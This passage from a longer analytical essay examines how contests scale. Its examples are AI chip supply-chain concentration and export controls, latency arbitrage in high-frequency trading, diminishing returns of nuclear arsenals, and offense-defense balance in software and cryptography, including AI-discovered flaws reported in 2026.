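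The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), which campaigns against monopolies, blames mergers and weak antitrust enforcement instead. It reports that acquisitions have cut the number of independent American semiconductor companies by over 40 per cent since 2010, and points out that advanced memory chips need similar investment but have an intensely competitive market. Mergers may well explain much of the consolidation across the wider industry, but they explain less at the leading edge, where GlobalFoundries dropped out even after buying the chipmaker Chartered and later IBM's semiconductor division. The comparison with memory is also more about price competition than the number of manufacturers, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

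### From market share to export controls

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration along the whole AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the participants' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

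| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest provider) | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

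Packaging joins processor and memory into a working AI chip. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. For several other steps, Akimitsu gives only the leading share. One company supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and Taiwan makes 92 per cent of leading-edge logic chips. The figure for models is the least reliable in the table because it comes from OpenRouter, one service that passes users' requests to different models. It excludes people who use a developer's own app, so it may well understate concentration.

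Concentration by country matters as much as concentration by company, because a government can give orders to all the firms in its territory, even fierce competitors. The production of leading AI models had a concentration score of only about 490 by developer in 2025, but about 5,540 by nationality in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all the developers were American or Chinese.

Akimitsu argues that a supplier of a scarce input threatens its customers mainly by withholding it. If a material makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling its price adds only 1 per cent to that cost, but losing it stops production. An antitrust authority can do little to stop a foreign supplier from doing this, and it cannot create a second ASML. A government with jurisdiction over the supplier can refuse an export licence.

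*AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the concentration of the supply chain in the United States and a few allied democracies as an opportunity for export controls. It estimated that running the same AI application on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It needed allies' cooperation to make the restrictions effective, since the Netherlands decides where ASML may send its machines. The think tank IFP calls access to large quantities of advanced chips America's main advantage over China in AI, but notes that China produces more PhD graduates in science and engineering and has several times the electricity generating capacity.

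According to CNAS (2026), American AI companies could not get enough chips by May 2026, so each chip sold or smuggled to China hurt them more. CNAS recommended that chips report their location and that the government tighten controls on high-bandwidth memory, because its three suppliers are easier to supervise than thousands of buyers. Whether a shortage of computing power can permanently hold back a rival's AI is a separate question.

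China has also restricted exports. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts. It began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. China gained this monopoly because producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium, a by-product of aluminium refining, when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, not because of research costs. Akimitsu considers gallium one of the easier chokepoints to remove, because Western refineries already process ore that contains it and would need only the equipment to recover it.

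### Subsidies, new entrants and Chinese catch-up

Governments have tried to expand chipmaking at home. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52 billion in grants and research funding and a 25 per cent tax credit for investment. In 2020 TSMC had less than 10 per cent of its capacity outside Taiwan, none of it at the leading edge. It has since announced three plants in Arizona and others in Japan and Germany. These plants reduce customers' dependence on Taiwan but not on TSMC. Rapidus, founded in Japan in 2022 with government backing, set out to enter directly at the 2 nm generation, with mass production planned for 2027. If it succeeded, it would be an exception to the pattern in Miao's data, which end in 2023 and show no new entrant at the advanced end.

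China's largest contract manufacturer, SMIC, is the strongest counter-example so far. Miao counts it with TSMC, Samsung and Intel as one of the four companies still pursuing the leading edge in 2023. SMIC skipped two generations, going from 28 nm to 14 nm and then to 7 nm. But its capacity at those generations was small, at most about 5 per cent of the world total for each. Making some advanced chips is much easier than making them in quantity at a competitive cost, although a state that wants them for its own use may not care much about the cost.

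Government subsidies for chipmaking have had mixed results. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, cited by Miao) found that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan reached the frontier with government support and a great deal of foreign technology, while decades of Chinese support achieved modest results until recently. China's national chip fund has spent tens of billions of dollars, but IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* reports that some of it was lost to corruption and waste. It also stresses the importance of tacit knowledge, which engineers gain only over years of work. Export controls are an attempt to cut China off from the foreign technology that its neighbours had.

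The controls may also help the companies they are meant to hold back. Miao estimates that mainland China accounts for 22 per cent of world demand for advanced chips. When foreign manufacturers cannot serve that demand, Chinese ones can sell chips that would otherwise be too late and too expensive to compete, and can spend the income on developing the next generation. In Miao's simulations of the American rules against investing in Chinese plants, the lagging firms sometimes catch up faster as a result. This depends on how well the rules stop knowledge from spreading, how large the protected market is, and how likely trade is to break down.

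## High-speed trading: large rewards for tiny leads

The payoff in high-speed trading is almost purely positional, because it depends on reaching the exchange before rivals and hardly at all on absolute speed. A trader a few millionths of a second behind the fastest may get nothing, whereas a power station slightly less efficient than the best can still sell its electricity, and last year's chip still finds buyers at a lower price.

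### How the first message takes the profit

A modern exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Firms called market makers post many of these offers and earn the spread, the small gap between their buying and selling prices. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

Suppose a market maker in New York is offering 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at $400.01 each. In Chicago, the price of futures contracts on the same index jumps, which makes a share of the fund worth $400.10. The New York offer is now out of date, or "stale". Several firms see the jump and send orders to buy, while the market maker tries to cancel the offer. If a buyer's order arrives first, that firm pays $400,010 for shares worth $400,100 and makes $90, while the firm in second place makes nothing. Traders call this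 *latency arbitrage*, latency being the delay between an event and a firm's response to it.

The winner needs no secret information, since everyone in the race has seen the same price. Being as fast as its rivals doesn't protect the market maker. If one of ten equally fast firms has posted the offer, the other nine will try to buy while that firm tries to cancel. Whose message the exchange handles first is a matter of chance, so the market maker loses nine times in ten. Market makers cover these losses by widening their spreads, which makes trading more expensive for other investors.

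### Faster trades, unchanged profits

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied this trade between Chicago and New York using exchange records from 2005 to 2011, accurate to the millisecond (a thousandth of a second). Over a minute or more, the prices of the futures and the fund moved almost together. But in 2011 their correlation was only about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and close to zero over one millisecond. One price moves first, and traders can profit until the other follows.

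The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per unit traded hardly changed, staying at about 0.08 index points while the index usually stood above 1,000. Faster firms reduced how long a stale offer lasted, but its value depended on how far the price had jumped in Chicago. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility, not with traders' speed. Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

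Trading firms spent heavily to be first. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between Chicago and New York, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Light in a vacuum needs about 8, so the cable was already close to the physical limit. Microwave links then eliminated most of the remaining delay above that limit. Firms also competed for speed in and around the exchanges' buildings, where they paid to put their computers next to the exchange's own and built trading programs directly into hardware. In terms of the contest success function, the physical limit made rivals' capabilities almost equal, but the contest was so decisive that the remaining differences still determined who won.

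In Budish and colleagues' model, firms keep entering the race until their total spending on speed equals the prize. If the prize is $75 million a year and competitive equipment costs each firm $15 million, five firms can just break even. If new equipment makes all five ten times as fast at the same cost, they still divide the same $75 million. All five would gain by agreeing to stop, but a firm that stopped alone would lose its share. The added speed makes prices in New York reflect news from Chicago a few milliseconds sooner, which is of almost no use to anyone deciding whether to build a factory or save for retirement.

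Faster trading was once worth much more than that. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, point out that replacing human dealers with computers clearly lowered the cost of trading, and most of the fall apparently came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Further increases in speed seem to have done little more for investors, but they remained valuable to the competing firms.

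### Counting the losers

Ordinary market data record only the winner of a race, so nobody could count the races directly. Aquilina and colleagues could because Britain's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over every message to and from its computers about the shares of 350 large companies. The records cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including orders for offers that had already gone and cancellations that came too late.

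The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, which usually meant within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
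| Total time those races took | 0.043 seconds a day |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22% |
| Most common margin between winner and first loser | 5–10 microseconds |
| Average profit per race | about £2 |
| Races won by the top three firms | about 55% |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

The margins were so small that in about 4 per cent of races, random delays in the exchange's own equipment caused it to process a later message before the one that had arrived first. Even the leading firms often lost. The most successful firm won 21 per cent of races and was the first loser in another 18 per cent, while the runner-up won 18 per cent and was the first loser in 27 per cent. The winner therefore changed from minute to minute, but it was usually one of the same six firms. As the gaps between these firms shrank, luck played a larger part in which of them won, but slower firms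 still had little chance of joining them.

Much of the money came from those slower firms. The top six did about 80 per cent of the successful buying and selling in races, while firms outside the group had posted 58 per cent of the offers taken. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the profits from racing at £42 for every £1 million of all trading, which came to about £60 million a year for British shares and $4.8 billion for the world's stock markets in 2018. They calculated that removing latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading with market makers by 17 per cent.

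The totals depend heavily on what counts as a race. Profits fall to £20 per £1 million traded with a window of 50 microseconds and rise to £74 with a window of three milliseconds, giving world totals of $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. If a race must include an attempt to cancel, the number of races and their estimated cost both drop to about 30 per cent of the baseline. About a fifth of races had lost money one second later, so some of the firms were acting on unreliable signals rather than collecting a certain profit. The world figure is the least reliable, because it is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange to countries with different markets. But it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, so the true total could be larger. All these figures are profits before the cost of equipment and staff, so the firms kept less.

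The leads that matter may since have become even smaller. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, claims that rivals on the German derivatives exchange Eurex gained an advantage of 3.2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) by buying three times the normal number of connections. Light travels about a metre in that time. Mosaic estimates that this has diverted €75 million to €100 million a year since 2022, according to Celent's *Déjà Queue*. Eurex disputes the allegations, and because the estimate comes from a complainant, it is far less reliable than the London data. But Eurex changed how it monitors traffic in April 2026, and market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* expected the change to end the technique.

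### Why the winners did not become powerful

Five billion dollars is about 0.005 per cent of world output. Large investors notice a 17 per cent difference in trading costs, but Aquilina and colleagues consider the burden small enough for ordinary households saving for retirement to ignore.

Winning a race also does little to widen a firm's lead. The winner gains about £2 and no head start in the next race. It can spend its profits on faster equipment, but its rivals can buy similar equipment, and the total prize depends on how often and how far prices move. In the feedback RAND describes, by contrast, a leader's gains give it more resources to compete with. Outside the exchange, a five-microsecond lead doesn't help a firm take over another industry, win an election or command an army. The firms' main political interest is in the rules of trading, and Aquilina and colleagues observe that those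 who profit from the race have good reason to defend the current system.

A positional contest can therefore give a large reward for a very small lead and still leave the winner with little power. The winner's power depends as much on what it can do with the prize as on how narrowly it won.

### Auctions that remove the reward for being first

The race also depends on a rule that exchanges could change. Budish and colleagues proposed *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

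In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel the stale offer before the auction. If it didn't, the firms trying to buy would have to outbid one another, pushing the price from $400.01 towards $400.10, and the market maker would receive most of the $90 that the fastest buyer used to take. An advantage of five microseconds would matter only when the news arrived in the last five of the interval's 100,000 microseconds, or one time in 20,000. Firms could still profit from understanding news better than their rivals, but they would have little reason to spend $300 million on a cable.

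The best evidence on such auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held one about every five seconds until March 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the exchange's 100 largest stocks with Korean stocks over the same months. After the switch, market makers in Taiwan lost more to traders who picked off their offers, as the theory predicts. Their other costs and profits fell by less, so trading became more expensive overall. In less frequently traded stocks, the two effects cancelled out. Prices did not become clearly more accurate.

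Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the same switch. It found that the number of shares on offer near the market price more than doubled, spreads narrowed, and volatility fell by 18 per cent relative to Hong Kong. Citadel Securities is a market maker with an interest in the outcome, and it estimated spreads from how much prices moved over two minutes. Indriawan and colleagues also had to approximate spreads under the auctions, but used the prices of unfilled orders, which are closer to what a trader would have paid. Two-minute volatility in Taiwan itself fell only about 5.5 per cent; the rest of the 18 per cent comes from assuming that it would otherwise have risen as Hong Kong's did. The increase in shares on offer may still have helped investors with large orders. Both studies had to separate the effects of the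 switch from those of the pandemic, which disrupted markets in the same month.

Both also found that trading volume rose. Exchanges earn much of their income from volume, and Indriawan and colleagues suspect that latency arbitrage produced the increase, which would give exchanges a reason to keep the race going even when investors would be better off without it. But auctions also have drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that they force traders to wait and leave them unsure whether their orders will be filled. An exchange that divides a scarce offer in proportion to order size also encourages traders to ask for more than they want. The economist Ravi Jagannathan has called for market experiments to find out why auctions have not caught on and what academic research may be missing.

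The American exchange IEX responded to the race by delaying all incoming orders by 350 microseconds rather than grouping them into batches. Several European exchanges do hold periodic auctions, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes. European regulators reported in April 2026 that such auctions had gained business since 2022 while ordinary continuous trading had declined. But the European auctions run alongside continuous markets, where the fastest firms can still race for stale offers.

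## Nuclear weapons and software attacks: when more force adds little

Being able to destroy an enemy's cities has a largely absolute payoff, unlike high-speed trading, where the payoff depends on being faster than rivals. A country that can already destroy those cities gains almost nothing from being able to do it twice, whatever its rival has. In the 1960s the American Defense Department estimated the point beyond which more weapons would add little, and both superpowers then built far more than that.

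### The assured destruction calculations

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted a rule for deciding how many missiles were enough. His budget memorandum, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, defined *assured destruction* as the "clear and unmistakable ability to destroy the societies" of the Soviet Union or China, even after a surprise attack. The number that mattered was therefore how many warheads would survive such an attack and reach their targets.

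McNamara at first required enough force to kill 25 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), he later lowered this to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, called the requirement a judgment that McNamara had reached and the President and Congress had accepted. Nobody had derived the thresholds from evidence about what would deter Soviet leaders.

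*How Much Is Enough?* (1971), as summarised in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, estimated that 100 delivered warheads of one megaton each would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of Soviet industry. Two hundred would raise those percentages to 21 and 72. Beyond that, according to the book, the returns diminished sharply compared with the cost. McNamara gave Congress another version of the calculation, with somewhat lower figures for the smallest numbers of warheads, which the Natural Resources Defense Council's *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* reproduces in full.

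| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per extra warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

The curve flattens because a country has only a few large cities. An attacker trying to kill as many people as possible aims first at the largest city, then at progressively smaller ones. McNamara told Congress that after about 850 warheads the next targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Industry was even more concentrated than population, so its curve flattened sooner. The first hundred warheads would destroy half of it, and the last 1,200 in the table would add only six percentage points.

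Larger bombs have diminishing returns too. The radius of destruction from a blast grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's yield, so the area destroyed grows with the yield to the power 2/3. A one-megaton bomb has ten times the yield of a 100-kiloton bomb but destroys only about 4.6 times the area, so ten of the smaller bombs would destroy more than twice as much.

The real saturation point was probably lower than McNamara's. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, noted that his calculation appeared to omit many effects, including radioactive fallout and the collapse of the economy survivors would depend on. They estimated that the equivalent of about 50 one-megaton bombs could destroy half of the Soviet Union's urban area by blast and fire. The Natural Resources Defense Council repeated the exercise with 1999 populations and a model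 that included mass fires. It found that 51 warheads of 475 kilotons each could threaten a quarter of Russia's population, and that 124 could threaten a quarter of the United States' population.

### Why stockpiles kept growing

Saturation let a smaller arsenal deter a larger one. In 1966 the United States had 934 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union between 310 and 364. McNamara nevertheless estimated that by 1971 the Soviet Union could kill 28 per cent of Americans even if the United States struck first. He rejected building enough defences and missiles to keep American deaths very low in any war, because it would be very expensive and would probably fail.

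But the United States and the Soviet Union both kept building warheads after they had "enough". According to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, thought 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union, although the fleet had to carry more so that 232 would survive an attack. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara put the number needed at 400, when the American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200. The whole American stockpile had reached about 30,000 by the mid-1960s, and the Soviet stockpile grew to a comparable size in the 1970s.

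Most of the extra weapons had a different purpose, "counterforce", which means destroying the enemy's weapons. The payoff from counterforce is positional, because it depends on what the enemy has. Leitenberg (1985) explains in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that cities are a roughly constant set of targets, but an enemy can multiply its missiles, move them or protect them. A missile that can destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch probably cannot destroy one built to withstand 2,000. If planners assign two warheads to each silo, a rival that digs 500 new silos gives them a reason to ask for 1,000 more warheads. The rival can then justify its own increase in the same way. McNamara stopped using counterforce to decide the size of the arsenal partly because the requirement had no upper limit.

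Politics also mattered. McNamara's former colleague McGeorge Bundy recalled that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. The United States had also promised to protect Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Few people easily believed that an American president would sacrifice Chicago for Hamburg, so governments kept looking for smaller, more "usable" weapons to make the promise more convincing.

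All this spending failed to free either side from the other's threat. Feiveson and colleagues calculated that in 1985 a first strike by either superpower could destroy at most about half of the other's strategic arsenal. Each had about 11,000 long- and intermediate-range warheads, so the country attacked would still have had more than 5,000. Feiveson and colleagues thought the attacker would need to destroy 99 per cent of the arsenal even to begin to escape retaliation.

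Diminishing returns narrowed the differences among the nuclear powers but not the gap between them and countries without nuclear weapons. In McNamara's table, the first hundred warheads do more damage to industry than the next 1,500. This is why a small nuclear state can deter a large one, while a state with no warheads has no such deterrent of its own. More than eighty years after the first test, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits almost all the others to doing without them.

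### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years only the United States had the bomb. It did not use the bomb to dominate the world, or even to stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe, although this monopoly might seem to be the kind of decisive strategic advantage Bostrom described. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in June. President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a signal and supplied West Berlin by air.

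One reason was that the American arsenal was still small enough for each additional bomb to add much to its power. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. The bombs had yields of about 20 kilotons, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In the Harmon Report of 1949, included in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020), a group of American officers assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

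The United States could destroy a city with an atomic bomb, but it needed soldiers to occupy one, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. The Soviet army could therefore deter an atomic attack by threatening Western Europe. Many Americans would also have refused to support an unprovoked war against a recent ally. The American government considered how to use its advantage, and in 1946 it offered to give up its bombs under a system of international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the offer.

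The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Spies inside the American project had helped the Soviet effort, and the Central Intelligence Agency had still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test. The United States had thousands of bombs by the mid-1950s, but by then the Soviet Union could retaliate. This shows that an exclusive technology can leak to a rival before its owner has built much of it. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence of what a government might have done with thousands of bombs and no nuclear opponent.

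### Whether superiority still pays

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a country with 5,000 warheads can have more influence than a country with 500, even if the damage curve flattens after a few hundred. In his account, a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks, in which each side raises the danger of war until one backs down. The side that would lose less in a war can accept more risk. Suppose that war would kill 20 per cent of one country's people and 60 per cent of the other's, and that each values the disputed issue as much as 2 per cent of its population. The first should accept up to a 10 per cent chance of war and the second only about 3 per cent.

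Kroenig compared 52 cases, each recording how one nuclear-armed state fared against another in a crisis. States with more warheads than their opponent got what they wanted in a little over half of cases, and states with fewer did so in about 15 per cent.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They examined about 200 threats that governments made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to give something up. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for threats from other states. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking things. An army can seize a disputed province, but a nuclear strike would ruin it and turn the rest of the world against the attacker, so opponents don't believe the threat.

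The two results conflict less than they seem to because they cover different cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted explicit demands for change, mostly against targets without nuclear weapons. Kroenig counted crises between nuclear powers, including those in which the stronger side was defending what it had. Kroenig's sample is also small, and several of the cases come from the same crisis, so they are not independent. In many cases the stronger side was the United States, which had other advantages. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had about 2,000 strategic weapons and the Soviet Union had 60 or 70, by Henry Kissinger's count. But the United States also had overwhelming naval and air power around Cuba, and it secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey, so the Soviet retreat is weak evidence that the warhead count decided the outcome.

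An older version of the dispute was about disarming attacks. Leitenberg describes how Paul Nitze, a former American defence official, feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles with a small part of its own force. Nitze argued that an American president would then hesitate to retaliate, because the remaining Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. If both sides foresaw this, the Soviet Union could win concessions without firing. Bundy, who had written in the 1960s that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history", disagreed. He, the strategist Bernard Brodie and the physicist Richard Garwin replied that the attack would fail for technical reasons and that no Soviet leader could count on American restraint.

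Bundy's argument depends on some weapons surviving. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy and sensors are making survival less certain. They estimated that an American land-based missile warhead had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For submarine-launched warheads, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. If an attacker aims two submarine warheads at each of 100 silos, and the warheads succeed or fail independently, about 83 silos survive at the 1985 rate and 4 at the 2017 rate. Satellites, drones and faster data processing also make it easier to find missiles that move on trucks.

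Four surviving missiles could still destroy four cities, so an attacker would need to be very confident of destroying the last few per cent of the arsenal. The defender might also launch when its radars detected the attack, leaving the attacker to hit empty silos. Submarines at sea remain difficult to find. Lieber and Press's argument is strongest for attacks on states with small arsenals and few submarines. Diminishing returns to additional warheads give those states little protection if an enemy can find and destroy all the warheads they have.

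### How attack and defence change with scale

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attacker and defender both increase their investment by the same proportion. Most earlier definitions of the balance between attack and defence assumed that only the ratio of investments matters, so if $3 million of attack can overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million can overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe used a contest success function in which total investment also matters.

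Their model starts with a list of all the ways an attack could succeed, such as through crossing points on a border or flaws in a program. Each side's spending covers some of these points, up to a maximum at each. The attacker succeeds at any point where its coverage exceeds the defender's by enough, and the results at all the points add up to the overall outcome.

At low levels of investment, the defender leaves gaps, and more investment gives the attacker more chances to exploit them. At high levels, the defender can fully cover every point. If full coverage of a point is enough to stop an attack there, the attacker can no longer succeed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

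In a hypothetical example, a border has ten crossing points, at most one division per side can usefully fight at each point, and an attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. With two divisions on each side, the defender places a fifth of a division at every point. The attacker sends one division to each of two points, loses 0.4 of a division at each, and gets 1.2 divisions through. With five divisions on each side, the defender has half a division at every point, which is enough to destroy a full attacking division, so no attackers get through.

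The software version concerns "zero days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker has enough resources to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find and repair *D*. If the two search independently, the expected number of zero days is

S = A × (N − D) / N

where neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*. With ten flaws, a defender that finds five leaves half of them open. An attacker that also finds five can expect half of its discoveries to be among them, or 2.5.

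| Flaws the defender finds (of 10) | Zero days for an attacker with equal resources | Zero days for an attacker with twice the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a piece of software has ten flaws. If the defender finds five or fewer, an attacker with twice the resources gets twice as many zero days. If the defender finds eight, the attacker's extra resources yield only 25 per cent more, and if the defender finds all ten, they add nothing. This last case is the strongest theoretical example of saturation protecting a weaker party, because a defender that has found every flaw is safe however far ahead the attacker is.

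Getting there may be very hard, however. The table counts flaws, but an attacker may need only one. If the defender has repaired nine flaws out of ten and the attacker has also found nine, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of knowing the one that remains. On this measure, the defender gains almost nothing until it repairs the last flaw. Real systems have several layers of protection, so one flaw is often not enough, but the difference between few flaws and no flaws can matter more than the table suggests.

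The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although every new version of a program may contain some. Defenders gain in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. The two sides may also find flaws in the same order if they use similar tools. An attacker who finds six when the defender finds four then gets only the last two, compared with 3.6 under independent search. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this overlap to help defenders. It also makes the contest more positional, since the attacker's success then depends entirely on its lead.

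The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that defenders achieve little by looking for flaws, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. The same model gives this result when each side finds only a small share of the flaws. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten at random, the defender's work reduces the number the attacker can expect to use from 10 to 9.9.

Some contests never reach the defensive phase. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting. If ten missiles arrive, one gets through on average. If both sides have a hundred times as many, a hundred get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. The same arithmetic is much worse for a city facing nuclear warheads, because even one getting through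 is too many. This helps explain why missile defence never freed the superpowers from the threat of nuclear attack by each other.

The economist Tom Cunningham also argues that the balance between attack and defence depends mainly on whether defenders can close gaps permanently. If they can, better searching by both sides eventually favours defence, because the gaps run out. If they can only monitor the gaps, their attention becomes the limit and better searching favours attack. Cunningham puts software flaws in the first group, but expects AI to help attackers forge convincing emails, because a filter can't detect a perfect forgery from the message alone.

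### Flaws that AI found in 2026

AI lets both sides search more, so it should move software along the curve in the table. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that researchers at the AI company had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find new attacks on two cryptographic methods. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. Defence is easiest in cases like HAWK, where researchers found the weakness before anyone relied on the method.

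Outsiders could easily check the HAWK result. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed, which nobody can confirm just by running it. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem describes the right problem.

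In August, AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models they want defenders to use, called for faster work on security. Their letter, described in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), said that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years. It also predicted more numerous and complicated AI attacks in the months ahead. Both can be true near the top of the attacker's curve, where defenders are fixing many flaws and attackers are still finding many. But nobody knows how many flaws the world's software contains, so nobody can say how close it is to the point where further searching favours defence.

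Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery in a joint statement on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the American government first. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards of the American standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics.

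*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) describes restrictions on access to the research. For now, two companies and one government know something important about everybody else's security, and this concentrates power in their hands even if none of them intends to use it.

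How long the advantage lasts depends on two things. The first is how soon somebody else makes the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too, although neither has said whether they found the same ones. They warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". The public announcement may also shorten the wait, since rivals now know that there is something to find.

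The other relevant period is the time until everyone has replaced the weak cryptography. A programmer can often repair an ordinary flaw with a few lines of code, but fixing a weakness in the mathematics requires replacing the method in every system that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several more years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals, local governments and owners of old industrial equipment have fewer engineers and will probably take longer.

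Suppose, for illustration, that a rival needs one year to repeat the discovery and the world needs four years to replace the old encryption methods. The first discoverers have an exclusive advantage for one year. For the next three years, the rival has the same knowledge, and the slowest defenders are exposed to both. In this example, the spread of knowledge would end the monopoly but increase the number of possible attackers. Only replacing the old methods would remove every attacker's advantage, and even that would not protect messages already copied and stored to decrypt later.

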